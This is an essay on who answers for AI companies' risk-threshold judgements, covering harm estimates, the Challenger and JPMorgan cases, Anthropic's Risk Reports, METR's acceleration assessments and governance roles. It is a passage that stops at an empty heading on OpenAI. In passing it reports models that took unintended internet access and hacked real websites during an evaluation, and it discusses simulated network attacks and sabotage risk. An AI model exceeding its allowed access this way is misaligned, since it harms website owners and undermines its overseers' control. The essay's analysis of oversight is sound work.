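The paper states unusually clearly how many of its inputs are its own assumptions. The figures for the ten types of attack were chosen to add up to $500 billion, and those for the effects of different release conditions have no source. The total also counts only extra attacks, although existing criminals would presumably use the model too. If their success rates rose to the levels that the paper assigns to the extra attacks by low- and middle-tier criminals, the same inputs would give about $164 billion instead of $68 billion. The paper also assumes that AI doesn't help defenders at all. If better defences prevented three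 quarters of the extra low-skill crime, the total would fall to about $31 billion.

None of these changes alters the result for a model that any customer can use, since even the lowest figure is far above $1 billion. The result for vetted customers could change much more easily, because it depends on how many criminals get past identity checks, monitoring and other controls, and the paper's assumptions about this are guesses. If vetted access exposed the public to a little over three times as much harm as assumed, the central estimate would exceed $1 billion. So whoever estimates how well the vetting works would in effect decide whether the release met the limit. Anterola and colleagues therefore make strong claims only about unrestricted access and treat the figure for vetted access as something auditors should test.

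The paper also gives two very different estimates of the chance that an AI-assisted attack on a large company's network succeeds from start to finish. Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack in 6 of 10 trials, which gives 60%. Multiplying the chances of success at each stage, using figures from SaferAI's ransomware scenario, gives 8.4%. Anterola and colleagues call this an open question and use 60%. If they had used 8.4%, their estimate of the added harm from such attacks would have been about $2.5 billion instead of $18 billion. The choice of method would therefore decide whether a company met a $10 billion limit on that harm. If the company published only one of the estimates, outsiders would not know it had a choice.

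The minimum cyber threshold they propose doesn't depend on any of these dollar figures. A model would need stronger safeguards once it could complete the whole simulated attack at all, with the computing budget, software and number of trials fixed in advance. This is a capability threshold, so it doesn't specify how much harm would follow.

### When one capability crosses one company's line but not another's

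Risk estimates and capability tests can also lead to different conclusions about the same model. OpenAI's "High" threshold for cybersecurity describes what a model can do, such as automating a complete attack on a reasonably well-defended target. Google DeepMind's September 2025 threshold is met only if the model helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale". Anterola and colleagues point out that the same capability could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's.

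Suppose a model can carry out such an attack, but its developer's analysts expect it to attract only a few extra attackers. The model crosses OpenAI's threshold regardless of that estimate. Under Google DeepMind's wording, the developer could conclude from the estimate that the added harm isn't severe. To challenge that conclusion, a critic would have to dispute the forecast about attackers, because rerunning the test wouldn't be enough.

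The difference affected how the two companies treated their models in April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the simulated attack in 2 of 10 trials. OpenAI classified it as High, added safeguards and started a trusted access programme. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 trials, but this triggered nothing in Anthropic's policy because version 3.0 had dropped the separate threshold for cyberattacks.

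For automated AI research, Anterola and colleagues don't estimate harm, because nothing like it has happened before. They propose a threshold of AI progress at least five times faster than the trend for at least three months. This reconciles Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds, which look quite different. Progress at double speed for a year, as in Anthropic's policy, gives 12 extra months of progress. Progress at five times the normal speed for three months, one reading of OpenAI's policy, also gives 4 × 3 = 12. But OpenAI's policy says "several months", and if that means six, its threshold requires twice as much extra progress as Anthropic's.

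They tested this threshold on Mythos Preview with an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Anthropic's models gained 16 points in the 134 days up to Mythos Preview's release, while an earlier 16-point gain took 357 days. Progress was therefore about 2.7 times as fast as the trend, well short of five times. The baseline relies on only two earlier models, and another pair could give a different answer.

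### Why there is no defensible biological figure

The same method failed to produce a number for biological weapons. Anterola and colleagues could describe the stages of an attack, but they couldn't observe any of the three inputs. There have been almost no sophisticated biological attacks in modern times, so the number of attempts is effectively zero, nobody has seen how often a complete attack succeeds, and the number of deaths is hypothetical. Experts can still give estimates, but nobody can check them against past attacks the way cybercrime estimates can be checked against records of data breaches.

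The estimate also depends heavily on how the analyst connects the stages. If an attacker must get through every stage, multiplying the probabilities gives a small number, and one very difficult stage keeps the total low. But an attacker may have several ways through a stage. If three independent ways each have a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 27%. An analyst who models only one of them would underestimate the probability of the whole attack by a factor of almost three. Experts still disagree about how many real alternatives exist.

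Tests of AI models don't settle the matter either. Some cover only the early, informational stages, where models already score near the maximum. Anthropic tested how much its models improved people's written laboratory plans. Claude Opus 4 raised their scores by a factor of 1.82 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just under the factor of two that Anthropic had specified beforehand. The trials were small, and the results had no confidence intervals. Anterola and colleagues warn that the differences between models may be noise. The same is true of the gap between 1.97 and 2, so the trials were too imprecise to show that Claude Opus 4.5 was safely below a factor of two.

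They conclude that nobody can yet state a defensible minimum threshold of this kind for biological risk. Setting one, they say, would mainly require expert estimates of how much AI helps at the hardest stages, with the uncertainty stated. This is not a finding that the risk is low. A company that published a precise biological risk figure today should expect to explain where it found evidence that they could not find.

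### The two Challenger estimates

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated, wrote in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The working engineers gave the higher figures and management gave the very low ones. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

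The managers' figure was implausible even before the accident, since rockets had failed far more often than that, and the accident made it much harder to defend. Challenger was lost on the shuttle programme's 25th flight. If the risk of a loss was 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of at least one loss in 25 flights was about 22%. If the risk was 1 in 100,000 per flight, that chance was about 1 in 4,000. The loss was therefore nearly 900 times as likely on the engineers' estimate as on the managers'. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

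Feynman suggested two explanations for management's confidence. Managers may have wanted to assure the government of NASA's success to keep the money coming, or they may have sincerely believed the figure because they communicated so poorly with their own engineers. The figure alone doesn't show which failing occurred. An investigator would also need to know who produced it, from what evidence, and whether they had seen the engineers' estimates.

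Managers didn't have to defend their low figure while nobody compared it with the engineers'. When Feynman compared them, he showed that two groups within one organisation disagreed by a factor of 1,000. If the managers had called the shuttle "very safe" and the engineers had called it "risky", both groups could have claimed afterwards that they had meant roughly the same thing. But the disagreement came to light only after seven people had died and a presidential commission was investigating. If the people who approved the launch had seen both figures, they would have had to choose one and defend the choice.

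### JPMorgan's new model

The "London Whale" losses of 2012 came from JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which held very large positions in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay. The bank set a formal limit on the office's "value at risk", an estimate of the loss that the office should exceed on only about one trading day in 20. In January 2012 the estimate went over the limit.

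The limit had worked so far, because it showed the bank that a portfolio had become too risky. The office could have reduced its positions. Instead, at the end of January, the bank adopted a new model it had been developing for the office, and the reported figure roughly halved. The office was back within its limit and then took more risk. In May the bank returned to the old model, which raised the office's reported average for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million. The positions eventually lost more than $6 billion.

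JPMorgan's own investigation found that staff ran the new model through spreadsheets and copied data into them by hand. One formula divided by the sum of two numbers when the modeller had meant to divide by their average. The sum is twice the average, so the error halved the formula's result and probably made prices look steadier than they were. The modeller worked for the office whose risk the model measured. A separate group reviewed the model before the bank used it, but there was some evidence that the group rushed under pressure and was more willing to overlook the flaws.

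For about three months the new figure protected everyone involved from blame, because the office could truthfully report that it was within its limit. A US Senate subcommittee later obtained emails, recorded calls and internal reports, and in 2013 it used them to publish a detailed account of who knew about the breach, who pressed for the new model and who approved it. The old and new figures covered the same positions at about the same time, so the subcommittee could show that the measured risk had fallen because the method changed.

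The head of the office left, the board halved the chief executive's pay for the year, and the bank paid regulators in the United States and Britain about $920 million. This was real accountability, but it depended on a Senate inquiry with the power to demand documents. Outsiders usually learn of such cases only when the losses are large, so the two disasters don't show how often people go unpunished for a convenient estimate.

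An AI company could easily end up in JPMorgan's position. Suppose its risk estimate is slightly over the limit a month before a launch, and its analysts have been developing a new model of how criminals behave. The new model may be better, and the company should be allowed to improve its methods. But a change of model that turns a fail into a pass deserves more scrutiny than one that doesn't. The company should run both models for a while, report both results, and have someone outside the product team explain the difference before anyone relies on the lower estimate.

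### Making the estimators answerable

The most obvious remedy is to separate the people who estimate the risk from those who want the release. The estimators should not report to the executive in charge of the product, and they should settle their assumptions before they see the test results. JPMorgan's experience suggests that formal separation is not enough, since its review group was separate from the office and still approved the model. NASA's engineers estimated the risk much more realistically than their managers did, but this did little good when the managers could rely on their own estimate. Estimators therefore also need enough time and direct access to whoever makes the decision.

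A company can easily test its reviewers by planting errors in the estimates they check. Murray and colleagues gave a cybersecurity expert 12 probabilities to review, after falsifying three of them and the reasons given for them. The expert objected to all three. This was a small test with one reviewer, in a field with plenty of historical data, so it doesn't show that reviewers would catch a bad guess about the number of attackers. But if a company's own reviewers missed planted errors, their approval of the real estimate would be weak evidence that it was sound.

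Publishing a range would help outsiders see how much the estimate depends on judgment. In the hospital example, a range of 40 to 200 attempts gives added harm of between $200 million and $1 billion, so the model might or might not be within the $300 million limit. A single best guess can also mislead. Suppose there is an 80% chance that criminals make 50 attempts a year and a 20% chance that they make 500. The most likely number gives $250 million of added harm, which is within the limit. But the average is 140 attempts, which gives $700 million. A limit on expected harm applies to the average, so the model exceeds it.

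It would be even more useful to publish the value at which each assumption would change the result. Readers could then concentrate on the inputs that matter and easily notice a value just on the convenient side of that point. The last column names the people I expect would have to defend each input.

| Assumption in the invented example | Value used | Value at which added harm equals the limit | Who should defend it |
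|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 100 | 60 | The analyst who counted them, with the definition of an attempt |
| Chance of success with the model | 2% | 1.6% | The head of the team that tested the model |
| Harm per success | $500 million | $300 million | The economist who estimated the damage |

Anterola and colleagues list their main assumptions with the evidence each one needs and a "likely owner", meaning the kind of party best placed to supply or contest that evidence. For the effect of release conditions, for instance, the likely owner is independent safeguard auditors. A company making a real decision should go further and record the name of the person who chose each value, the date, and the alternatives rejected. If that person leaves, a successor should have to adopt the assumption or change it, so that it doesn't become one of the orphaned decisions that Bovens describes.

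However, naming the analyst who estimates 50 attempts must not excuse the executive who releases the model. The analyst should answer for the evidence behind the estimate, and the executive for relying on it, especially after learning that an estimate of 61 would have changed the result.

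## Deciding when the evidence is unclear

A threshold settles a decision only if the company can tell which side of it a model is on, and often it can't. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it reported that preset capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company was unsure whether they had passed it, and it thought the science of testing was too immature to give a definite answer. In these cases the outcome depends heavily on who has to prove what, and on how much the company would lose by deciding that a model has passed the threshold.

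### The precaution of May 2025

ASL-3, one of the AI Safety Levels in Anthropic's earlier policies, required stricter safeguards than the ordinary ASL-2. These safeguards were aimed mainly at stopping people with modest resources and expertise from making chemical or biological weapons. They included classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests and answers) and stronger protection against theft of the model.

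In May 2025 Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4, then its most capable model, without having determined that the model needed them. Anthropic's models had become good enough at biology to pass most of the tests the company could run quickly, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low. But passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time the trial ended.

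A later trial shows why such evidence is hard to use. According to *Section 2*, a set of notes on the tests of Claude Mythos Preview, participants in a virology exercise scored 0.27 on average in the control group and 0.68 with the model working as an agent. Participants with the model's help still averaged 4.3 critical failures. People can therefore cite the scores to argue that the model is dangerous, or the failures to argue that an attacker would still fail.

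Anthropic added the safeguards because it could not show that they were unnecessary. It also published a report explaining why it believed they met the standard. Holden Karnofsky, who worked on that report, recalls that when someone proposed changing the filters, colleagues pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. This is a small example of people behaving differently because they expected to have to account for their decisions.

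However, the safeguards had a large gap. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers did not cover these chats from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed the classifiers, until April 2026. For 11 months, then, Anthropic did not fully carry out its cautious decision about the threshold. Anyone holding a company to such a decision needs to check both that the company announced the safeguards and that they are running.

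Caution was also fairly cheap in this case. Anthropic says it could implement ASL-3 at reasonable cost. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model has crossed a threshold, and that releasing it without safeguards would then cause $1 billion of expected harm. Safeguards would prevent up to $300 million of expected harm, so they would be worth paying $50 million for, even though the model probably hasn't crossed. If caution instead meant a pause that cost $5 billion, the same evidence would favour going ahead, at least for a company that counted only these costs. Its executives would also have a strong reason to hope that the 30% estimate was too high.

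### Claude Opus 4.6 and its successors

Anthropic's thresholds for automated AI research put it closer to that second position. The lower of the two thresholds in its old policy, AI R&D-4, was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. If a model crossed it, the company had to identify the most pressing risks from the model pursuing its own goals and explain how the company had reduced them.

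In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". To prepare for this difficulty, it had promised when it launched the previous model, Opus 4.5, to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. It therefore published one for Opus 4.6 regardless of its determination, and rated the risk as "very low but not negligible".

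This was a good way to handle an unclear result, because less depended on whether the company got the determination right. It works only when the extra duty is small enough that the company can accept performing it unnecessarily, which is true of writing a report but not of stopping development for a year.

The tests soon became even less helpful. *Autonomy Threat Models*, from the same notes on Mythos Preview, reports that the April 2026 model beat the best human performance on every automated research task in Anthropic's collection. The tasks could no longer distinguish a model slightly better than a person from one that could replace a research team. Anthropic concluded that the model was below the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. Part of its evidence was an internal survey with 18 responses. Even if the 18 were a random sample and all agreed, as many as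 15% of the staff could have disagreed. The respondents also worked for Anthropic, which wanted to use and sell the model.

By August Anthropic had a more definite test, called CoBench. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI developments, describes it in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Models taking it have to find the causes of problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. It excludes problems that Mythos Preview could diagnose reliably. Anthropic thinks a model that scored 85% could fully replace its research staff. Its best internal model, "Model 2", scored 62.8%.

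Critics can hold Anthropic to the 85% mark. If a later model scores 90% and Anthropic still denies that the model could replace its staff, someone will have to explain why. But Mythos Preview scored 54.8% and its successor, Mythos 5, only 50.3%, although Anthropic called Mythos 5 the most capable model it had trained. A test that ranks the two models in the wrong order can't support fine distinctions. Outsiders also can't rerun it, because the problems come from Anthropic's confidential work.

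### Karnofsky on the pressure to stay below the line

Karnofsky has given the most candid insider account of how such decisions felt. He worked with METR on the original idea for these policies in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the work on its 2026 policy. When Anthropic released that policy, he explained why he had spent about a year pushing for the change.

The old policy's higher thresholds implied that Anthropic would have to protect its models from theft by state-backed attackers. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would cross those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the protection ready by then without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar. Declaring a model over a threshold could have been extremely damaging to the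 company, and he thought it would have done the public little good. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities and that safeguards were on track, though he did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable calls.

His testimony that Anthropic was under pressure to reach convenient conclusions is more useful than his judgment that its calls were reasonable. Few employees would invent such pressure at their own company, though the story did support the rewrite he was defending. But an insider who feels the pressure is poorly placed to judge whether it affected the results, because people who reason towards the answer they want usually find their reasoning sound. To check his judgment, outsiders would need the evidence that Anthropic had at the time, including any evidence against the calls.

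Karnofsky concluded that risk assessments would be more honest if the company didn't attach excessive consequences to them. Under the old policy, staff had to argue either that a model was below the threshold or that the safeguards were good enough. The new policy drops the implied promise to pause, and its Risk Reports are supposed to describe the level of risk, whatever it is.

### Whether honest reports require weaker rules

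Decent evidence supports the mechanism he describes. People in the studies that Lerner and Tetlock reviewed shifted towards what their audience wanted to hear, and some English ambulance services altered their recorded response times once managers' jobs depended on them. An analyst whose finding could halt the company's main business faces much more pressure than an ambulance dispatcher.

However, the ambulance services' real response times also seem to have improved under that threat. Without a penalty attached to an AI threshold, a company might therefore report honestly that a model is dangerous and release it anyway.

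Karnofsky thinks the old policy worked because everyone at Anthropic knew that the company had publicly declared a goal and that its leaders supported it, not because of the threat of a pause. His best example is the work on "jailbreaks", which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. Making the filters hard to evade required help from many teams that had other priorities, and he believes the policy got them to cooperate. He concludes that goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable. Missing one would still embarrass the company, annoy its leaders and count against people in performance reviews.

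This is good evidence that a threshold can change a company's behaviour when compliance is affordable, but much weaker evidence about cases where embarrassment would have to outweigh billions of dollars. Karnofsky concedes that nothing in the new policy forces a company to write a good Risk Report. He hopes outsiders will compare companies' reports and put pressure on the companies with worse ones.

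The argument for binding rules, as for limits set in advance, is that they still hold when a company is rushing towards a release. Mowshowitz wants companies to honour their thresholds even when they think a particular crossing shouldn't count. He accepts that companies must sometimes loosen their rules, but thinks they should need much stronger reasons to do so in response to a model they are about to release. Karnofsky replies that a rule written years earlier may require a large sacrifice that doesn't make anyone safer. He expects that if one company paused, some competitors would treat the pause as an opportunity.

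Both identify a real danger, and which is worse depends on how good the rule is and how much we trust the people who would otherwise decide. There are also options in between. A company could keep the consequence of crossing a threshold but, as with risk estimates, have someone with no stake in the release determine whether a model has crossed it. It could also punish staff for concealing evidence but never for reporting that a model has crossed the threshold.

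Splitting a company's duties into smaller steps would also help. If all the duties begin at one threshold and crossing it costs $5 billion, an analyst who nudges an estimate from just above the threshold to just below it saves the company $5 billion. If the duties instead increase in ten steps that cost $500 million each, the same nudge saves $500 million. There would be more thresholds to argue about, but much less reason to cheat at any one of them.

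### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic states the conclusions of its Risk Reports in words, and for a long time those words hardly changed. In a pilot report on the company's models as of summer 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that a model acting on its own would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. In February 2026 Anthropic gave almost the same rating to the risk of sabotage by the more capable Opus 4.6. It used the same words for known chemical and biological weapons. It rated the risk from automated research "very low", but METR (2026) thought Anthropic had not adequately supported that conclusion. For novel weapons, Anthropic chose "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty".

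Then in August Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Mowshowitz reports that models in an evaluation had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. By the same account, Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI led it to review its records, which bears on how well it could detect misbehaviour.

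Neither "low" nor "very low" seems to have a numeric meaning. In February Anthropic explained what it meant by a "very large increase" in the likelihood of a global catastrophe, giving a proportional rise of at least 50% as an example, but its table of ratings has no such explanation for "low" or "very low". The summary rates all four risks "low", although the table rates three of them "very low". Mowshowitz, who read the 186-page August report, didn't think it strictly defined "very low", "low" or "medium" either.

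It isn't even clear what the words mean. The August report defines misalignment risk as expected catastrophic harm after safeguards, so a rating has to account for both the likelihood of a catastrophe and its size. Most people would call a 1 in 10,000 chance very low, but if the catastrophe would kill everyone, that chance amounts to 800,000 expected deaths, which few people would call very low. Readers who don't know whether Anthropic was rating the probability or the expected harm can't tell whether its rating is reassuring.

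The August rating also mixes the level of risk with confidence in the estimate. Anthropic thought its arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low", but it chose "low" because it had become less certain. That was cautious, but a reader can't tell from the word "low" whether the company thinks models have become more dangerous or is less sure of its own reasoning.

Mowshowitz points out another problem with the arithmetic. Anthropic assessed the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low". If that risk is part of the total, the total can't be "very low", because a sum of risks can't be smaller than any one of them. Anthropic may have meant "very low" to cover only the other risks. If it had published figures, anyone could have added them up and asked about a discrepancy.

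As far as outsiders can tell, the new rating did not require anyone to do anything. Anthropic's duties depend on capability thresholds and publication dates, and it has to argue that the benefits justify the risks whatever the rating. According to Axios, the company was not slowing its AI development in general. It had no plans to release Model 2, but it described this as normal for the many exploratory models it trains. This fits Karnofsky's view that companies find it easier to report bad news when there is no penalty, but it also shows that such news can have little effect.

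The ratings have been unclear in other ways too. Two versions of the safety documentation for Mythos 5 contain the same sentence about alignment risk, except that the risk "remains" very low in one and "remains" low in the other. According to Mowshowitz, the August report also retroactively revised a February rating from "very low" to "low". The revision appears in the part on chemical and biological weapons, so the missing filters were probably the reason. If so, the February rating was wrong because Anthropic didn't know that an important safeguard had been partly off. Anthropic deserves credit for correcting the rating publicly, but without numbers nobody can tell how large the error was.

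### How differently people read probability words

Some of the best evidence on this problem comes from psychological research on climate reports. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses a fixed set of phrases for probabilities and publishes what each one means. "Very unlikely", for example, means a chance below 10%. In *Effective communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (2012), David Budescu, Han-Hui Por and Stephen Broomell asked American adults to read sentences containing these phrases and estimate the probabilities the scientists intended.

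People consistently gave estimates closer to 50% than the definitions allowed. Their estimates also varied widely, and the differences were related to their ideology and their views on climate change. When the researchers put the numeric range next to the phrase, people agreed more with each other and with the official definitions, regardless of their political views. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu et al., 2014) found similar results in 24 countries.

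These readers had no power over climate policy, and a company's directors know far more about AI than a typical survey participant knows about the climate. But experts can also disagree about what such phrases mean. In 1951 American intelligence analysts warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, who had helped produce the estimate, meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed to the wording what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

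A vague phrase can mislead the people who rely on it and protect the people who wrote it. In 1961 the staff of the US Joint Chiefs advised President Kennedy that the planned invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs had a "fair chance" of success. The officer responsible for the phrase later said he had meant odds of about three to one against. Kennedy approved the invasion, which failed within days. With wording this vague, the staff could say they had never promised success, and the White House could say nobody had warned it that failure was likely. Neither could have said this if the advice had put the chance of success at 25%.

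Anthropic could defend its ratings in a similar way. After a catastrophe, it could point out that "low" does not mean zero. If nothing happened, it could say that the rating had been right. To test such a rating, critics would need to know whether "low" rules out a chance of 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 100.

Anthropic could fix this by publishing a numeric range with each word and rating its confidence separately, as the IPCC does. The range could be very wide. A company that thinks the yearly chance of a catastrophe is somewhere between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100 can say so without claiming to be precise, and a director who saw that range would know to ask about its upper end. If the company found the range embarrassing to publish under the heading "very low", it would have a good reason to choose another heading.

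### Whether AI progress had doubled

The hardest recent case involves a numeric threshold, Anthropic's doubling of the pace of AI progress through automation. In August 2026 the company said it had seen some acceleration but not yet a doubling. Axios and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) report that the company was less confident than before.

Anthropic described the doubling as a "potential early warning" of much faster progress, in which AI systems improve AI systems and effective scale grows between 1,000-fold and 10-billion-fold in a year. In the example in Anthropic's policy, effective scale normally grows ninefold a year. At that rate, 1,000-fold growth would take about 3.1 years and 10-billion-fold growth about 10.5 years. The warning therefore comes at twice the normal pace and the danger begins at only about three times the normal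 pace, so a late warning could leave very little time.

METR spent about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times and adds that METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration.

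If the best estimate is two, the true figure is about as likely to be above the threshold as below it. On that evidence, a company that assumes a threshold has been crossed unless it can rule this out would have to count it as crossed, but one that waits for proof could say it hasn't been. Anthropic's policy doesn't settle how sure the company has to be that a threshold has or hasn't been crossed.

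The choice of baseline also matters. METR compared recent progress with an earlier period, whereas the policy refers to the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to research. If AI was already speeding up progress by 20% in the earlier period, a doubling since then is 2.4 times the pace without AI. If the fastest period before AI's help was 20% quicker than METR's baseline, the same doubling is only about 1.7 times that fastest pace.

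METR published two more findings later in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) reported that models' "time horizons" were doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In 2025 METR had estimated a doubling time of about seven months since 2019, and closer to four months in 2024 alone. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) used OpenAI's data on how well base models predict unseen text, and found that the models' prediction errors had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

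| Measure | Pace compared with the earlier pace | Whose models |
|---|---|---|
| METR's estimate from Anthropic's internal data | About 2 times (1.3 to 3) | Anthropic |
| Time horizons, compared with the trend since 2019 | About 1.9 times | Public models |
| Time horizons, compared with 2024 alone | About 1.1 times | Public models |
| Errors in predicting text | About 7 times | OpenAI |

Only the first row is about Anthropic, so the others can't settle whether it crossed its own threshold. METR also used new tasks for its latest time horizons, which makes the comparison with older trends rough. But the table shows that reasonable choices of measure and baseline can put the pace above or below two, which gives a company a lot of freedom if it can make those choices after seeing the results.

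Outsiders can't easily check the most relevant estimate. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it listed the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. It also warned that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

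Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who didn't work on the assessment or see the unredacted version, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) also calculated how much faster researchers would have to work to meet the threshold. In the policy's example, doubled progress means 81-fold growth in a year. If computing power still only triples, algorithms have to improve 27-fold, which normally takes three years. Cotra's own range is about two to three times the normal speed.

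Better algorithms also require computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simple model, research speed grows with the square root of the researchers' labour, so going two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour. New ideas then become harder to find, and Cotra suggests that the multiple needed today may be around ten. Anthropic's staff informally reported being about twelve times as productive. These self-reports are weak evidence, since people are often poor judges of their own productivity, but they are consistent with doubled progress. In April, by contrast, Anthropic had argued that a productivity gain of about four times did not amount to a doubling.

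Anthropic's statements changed quickly. In the safety documentation for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic wrote that the model's effect on the pace of research was "in line with current trends". That doesn't establish whether Anthropic had met the threshold, because the current trend could itself be twice as fast as the old one. In early November the company told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR then called a crossing by July plausible, and a few days later Anthropic disclosed in a filing that it had met the threshold.

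This fits Karnofsky's view, since Anthropic announced that it had crossed the line when crossing no longer implied a pause, but other factors could also explain the announcement. Anthropic's models had improved since August, METR had just published its findings, and a company that sells shares can face legal penalties for misleading investors. News of rapid progress may also have helped the share price. One disclosure can't show which of these factors mattered most.

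If METR's suspicion about July is right, Anthropic recognised the crossing about four months late. Anthropic can truthfully reply that the evidence was unclear in August, and because its policy doesn't set a standard of proof, nobody can show that it broke the policy. The company could close this gap by promising, for example, to treat the threshold as crossed once it thinks there is at least a 25% chance that progress has doubled. METR's October estimate would have easily met that standard. For July, a reviewer could have asked the people who made the determination what probability they had in mind and why it was below 25%.

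## Approving the decision: named officers, committees and boards

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, approve every Risk Report, including its conclusions about thresholds. They would therefore be the people to ask about the July judgment. It is less clear who can require them to explain their decisions.

### Anthropic

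Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, the company's specialists assess the risks and draft a Risk Report. Other employees comment on the draft, looking in particular for weak methods and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The chief executive and the officer receive the report and the comments, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether any development or release plans that depend on it can go ahead. They "promptly" share their decision, the report and the employees' comments with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect a majority of its directors.

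If the toxin case happened at Anthropic, the specialists would have to explain their estimate to the two executives, and the executives would have to explain to the directors why they had relied on it. If an engineer had commented that the tests left out software an attacker would have, neither the executives nor the directors could plausibly say later that nobody had warned them. But Anthropic doesn't promise the engineer a reply, so the executives could approve the report without writing down why they disagreed.

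The board and the Trust normally hear about the decision only after the executives have made it. Directors can still dismiss a chief executive, and the Trust can replace directors, but these drastic measures are poorly suited to a disagreement about one model that customers may already be using.

The order changes when marginal risk "plays a major role in a decision to move forward". The board and the Trust must then both explicitly approve the report. This extra check is sensible because a comparison with rivals can be used to excuse almost any level of risk. However, Anthropic hasn't specified who decides whether marginal risk played a major role. Since the officer's duties include making judgment calls about what the policy means, the officer could end up deciding whether their own decision needs the board's consent.

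Anthropic could fix this with a simple test. Suppose a report gives three reasons for a release: the filters stop most misuse, the model helps defenders, and competitors already offer something similar. The executives would have to state in writing whether they would have approved the release without the reason about competitors. If they would not have, the board and the Trust would have to approve it.

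This procedure applies to Risk Reports, which don't accompany every new model. Between reports, the officer approves "relevant" releases based on the company's risk assessments, and Anthropic publishes a separate analysis if the new model is significantly more capable. When a model is released, the last report the board saw may therefore be about earlier models. For some models that Anthropic uses internally between reports, the next report must describe how the company made the decision and whether it still looks reasonable. It would be worth requiring this account of past conduct for public releases too.

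### An officer who interprets the policy and applies it

Anthropic's commitment to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer dates from the first version of its policy (GovAI, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*). The policy doesn't name the officer. In October 2024 Anthropic announced that Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, would take over the role from Sam McCandlish, a fellow co-founder. McCandlish had spoken of the temptation to make the tests too easy. Co-founders understand the models and have the standing to stop a launch, which a junior compliance officer might not. But they also own large stakes in a company that makes its money from releasing models.

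The officer's duties include proposing changes to the policy, interpreting it, approving decisions under it and receiving reports that someone has broken it. In a legal system, different people would write the law, judge cases and hear complaints about the judge. But giving all these duties to one officer has an advantage, because there is only one person to ask about a decision. If a separate legal team interpreted the policy, the officer could claim to have merely applied its reading, and the legal team could reply that it had not approved any release.

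Combining the roles makes it easier to identify who is responsible but harder to catch that person's mistakes. Mistakes would be easier to catch if the officer had to record each important interpretation and send it to the board before relying on it. Anthropic's statements about whether it had met its threshold for automated research would have been much easier to follow if readers had known how the officer understood "observe or expect" at the time.

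Another gap is that Anthropic doesn't say what happens if the two approvers disagree about releasing a model. It says only that the chief executive and the officer "will make the ultimate determination" together. If both must agree, the officer can veto a release, but if the chief executive can overrule the officer, the officer's role is only advisory.

### OpenAI

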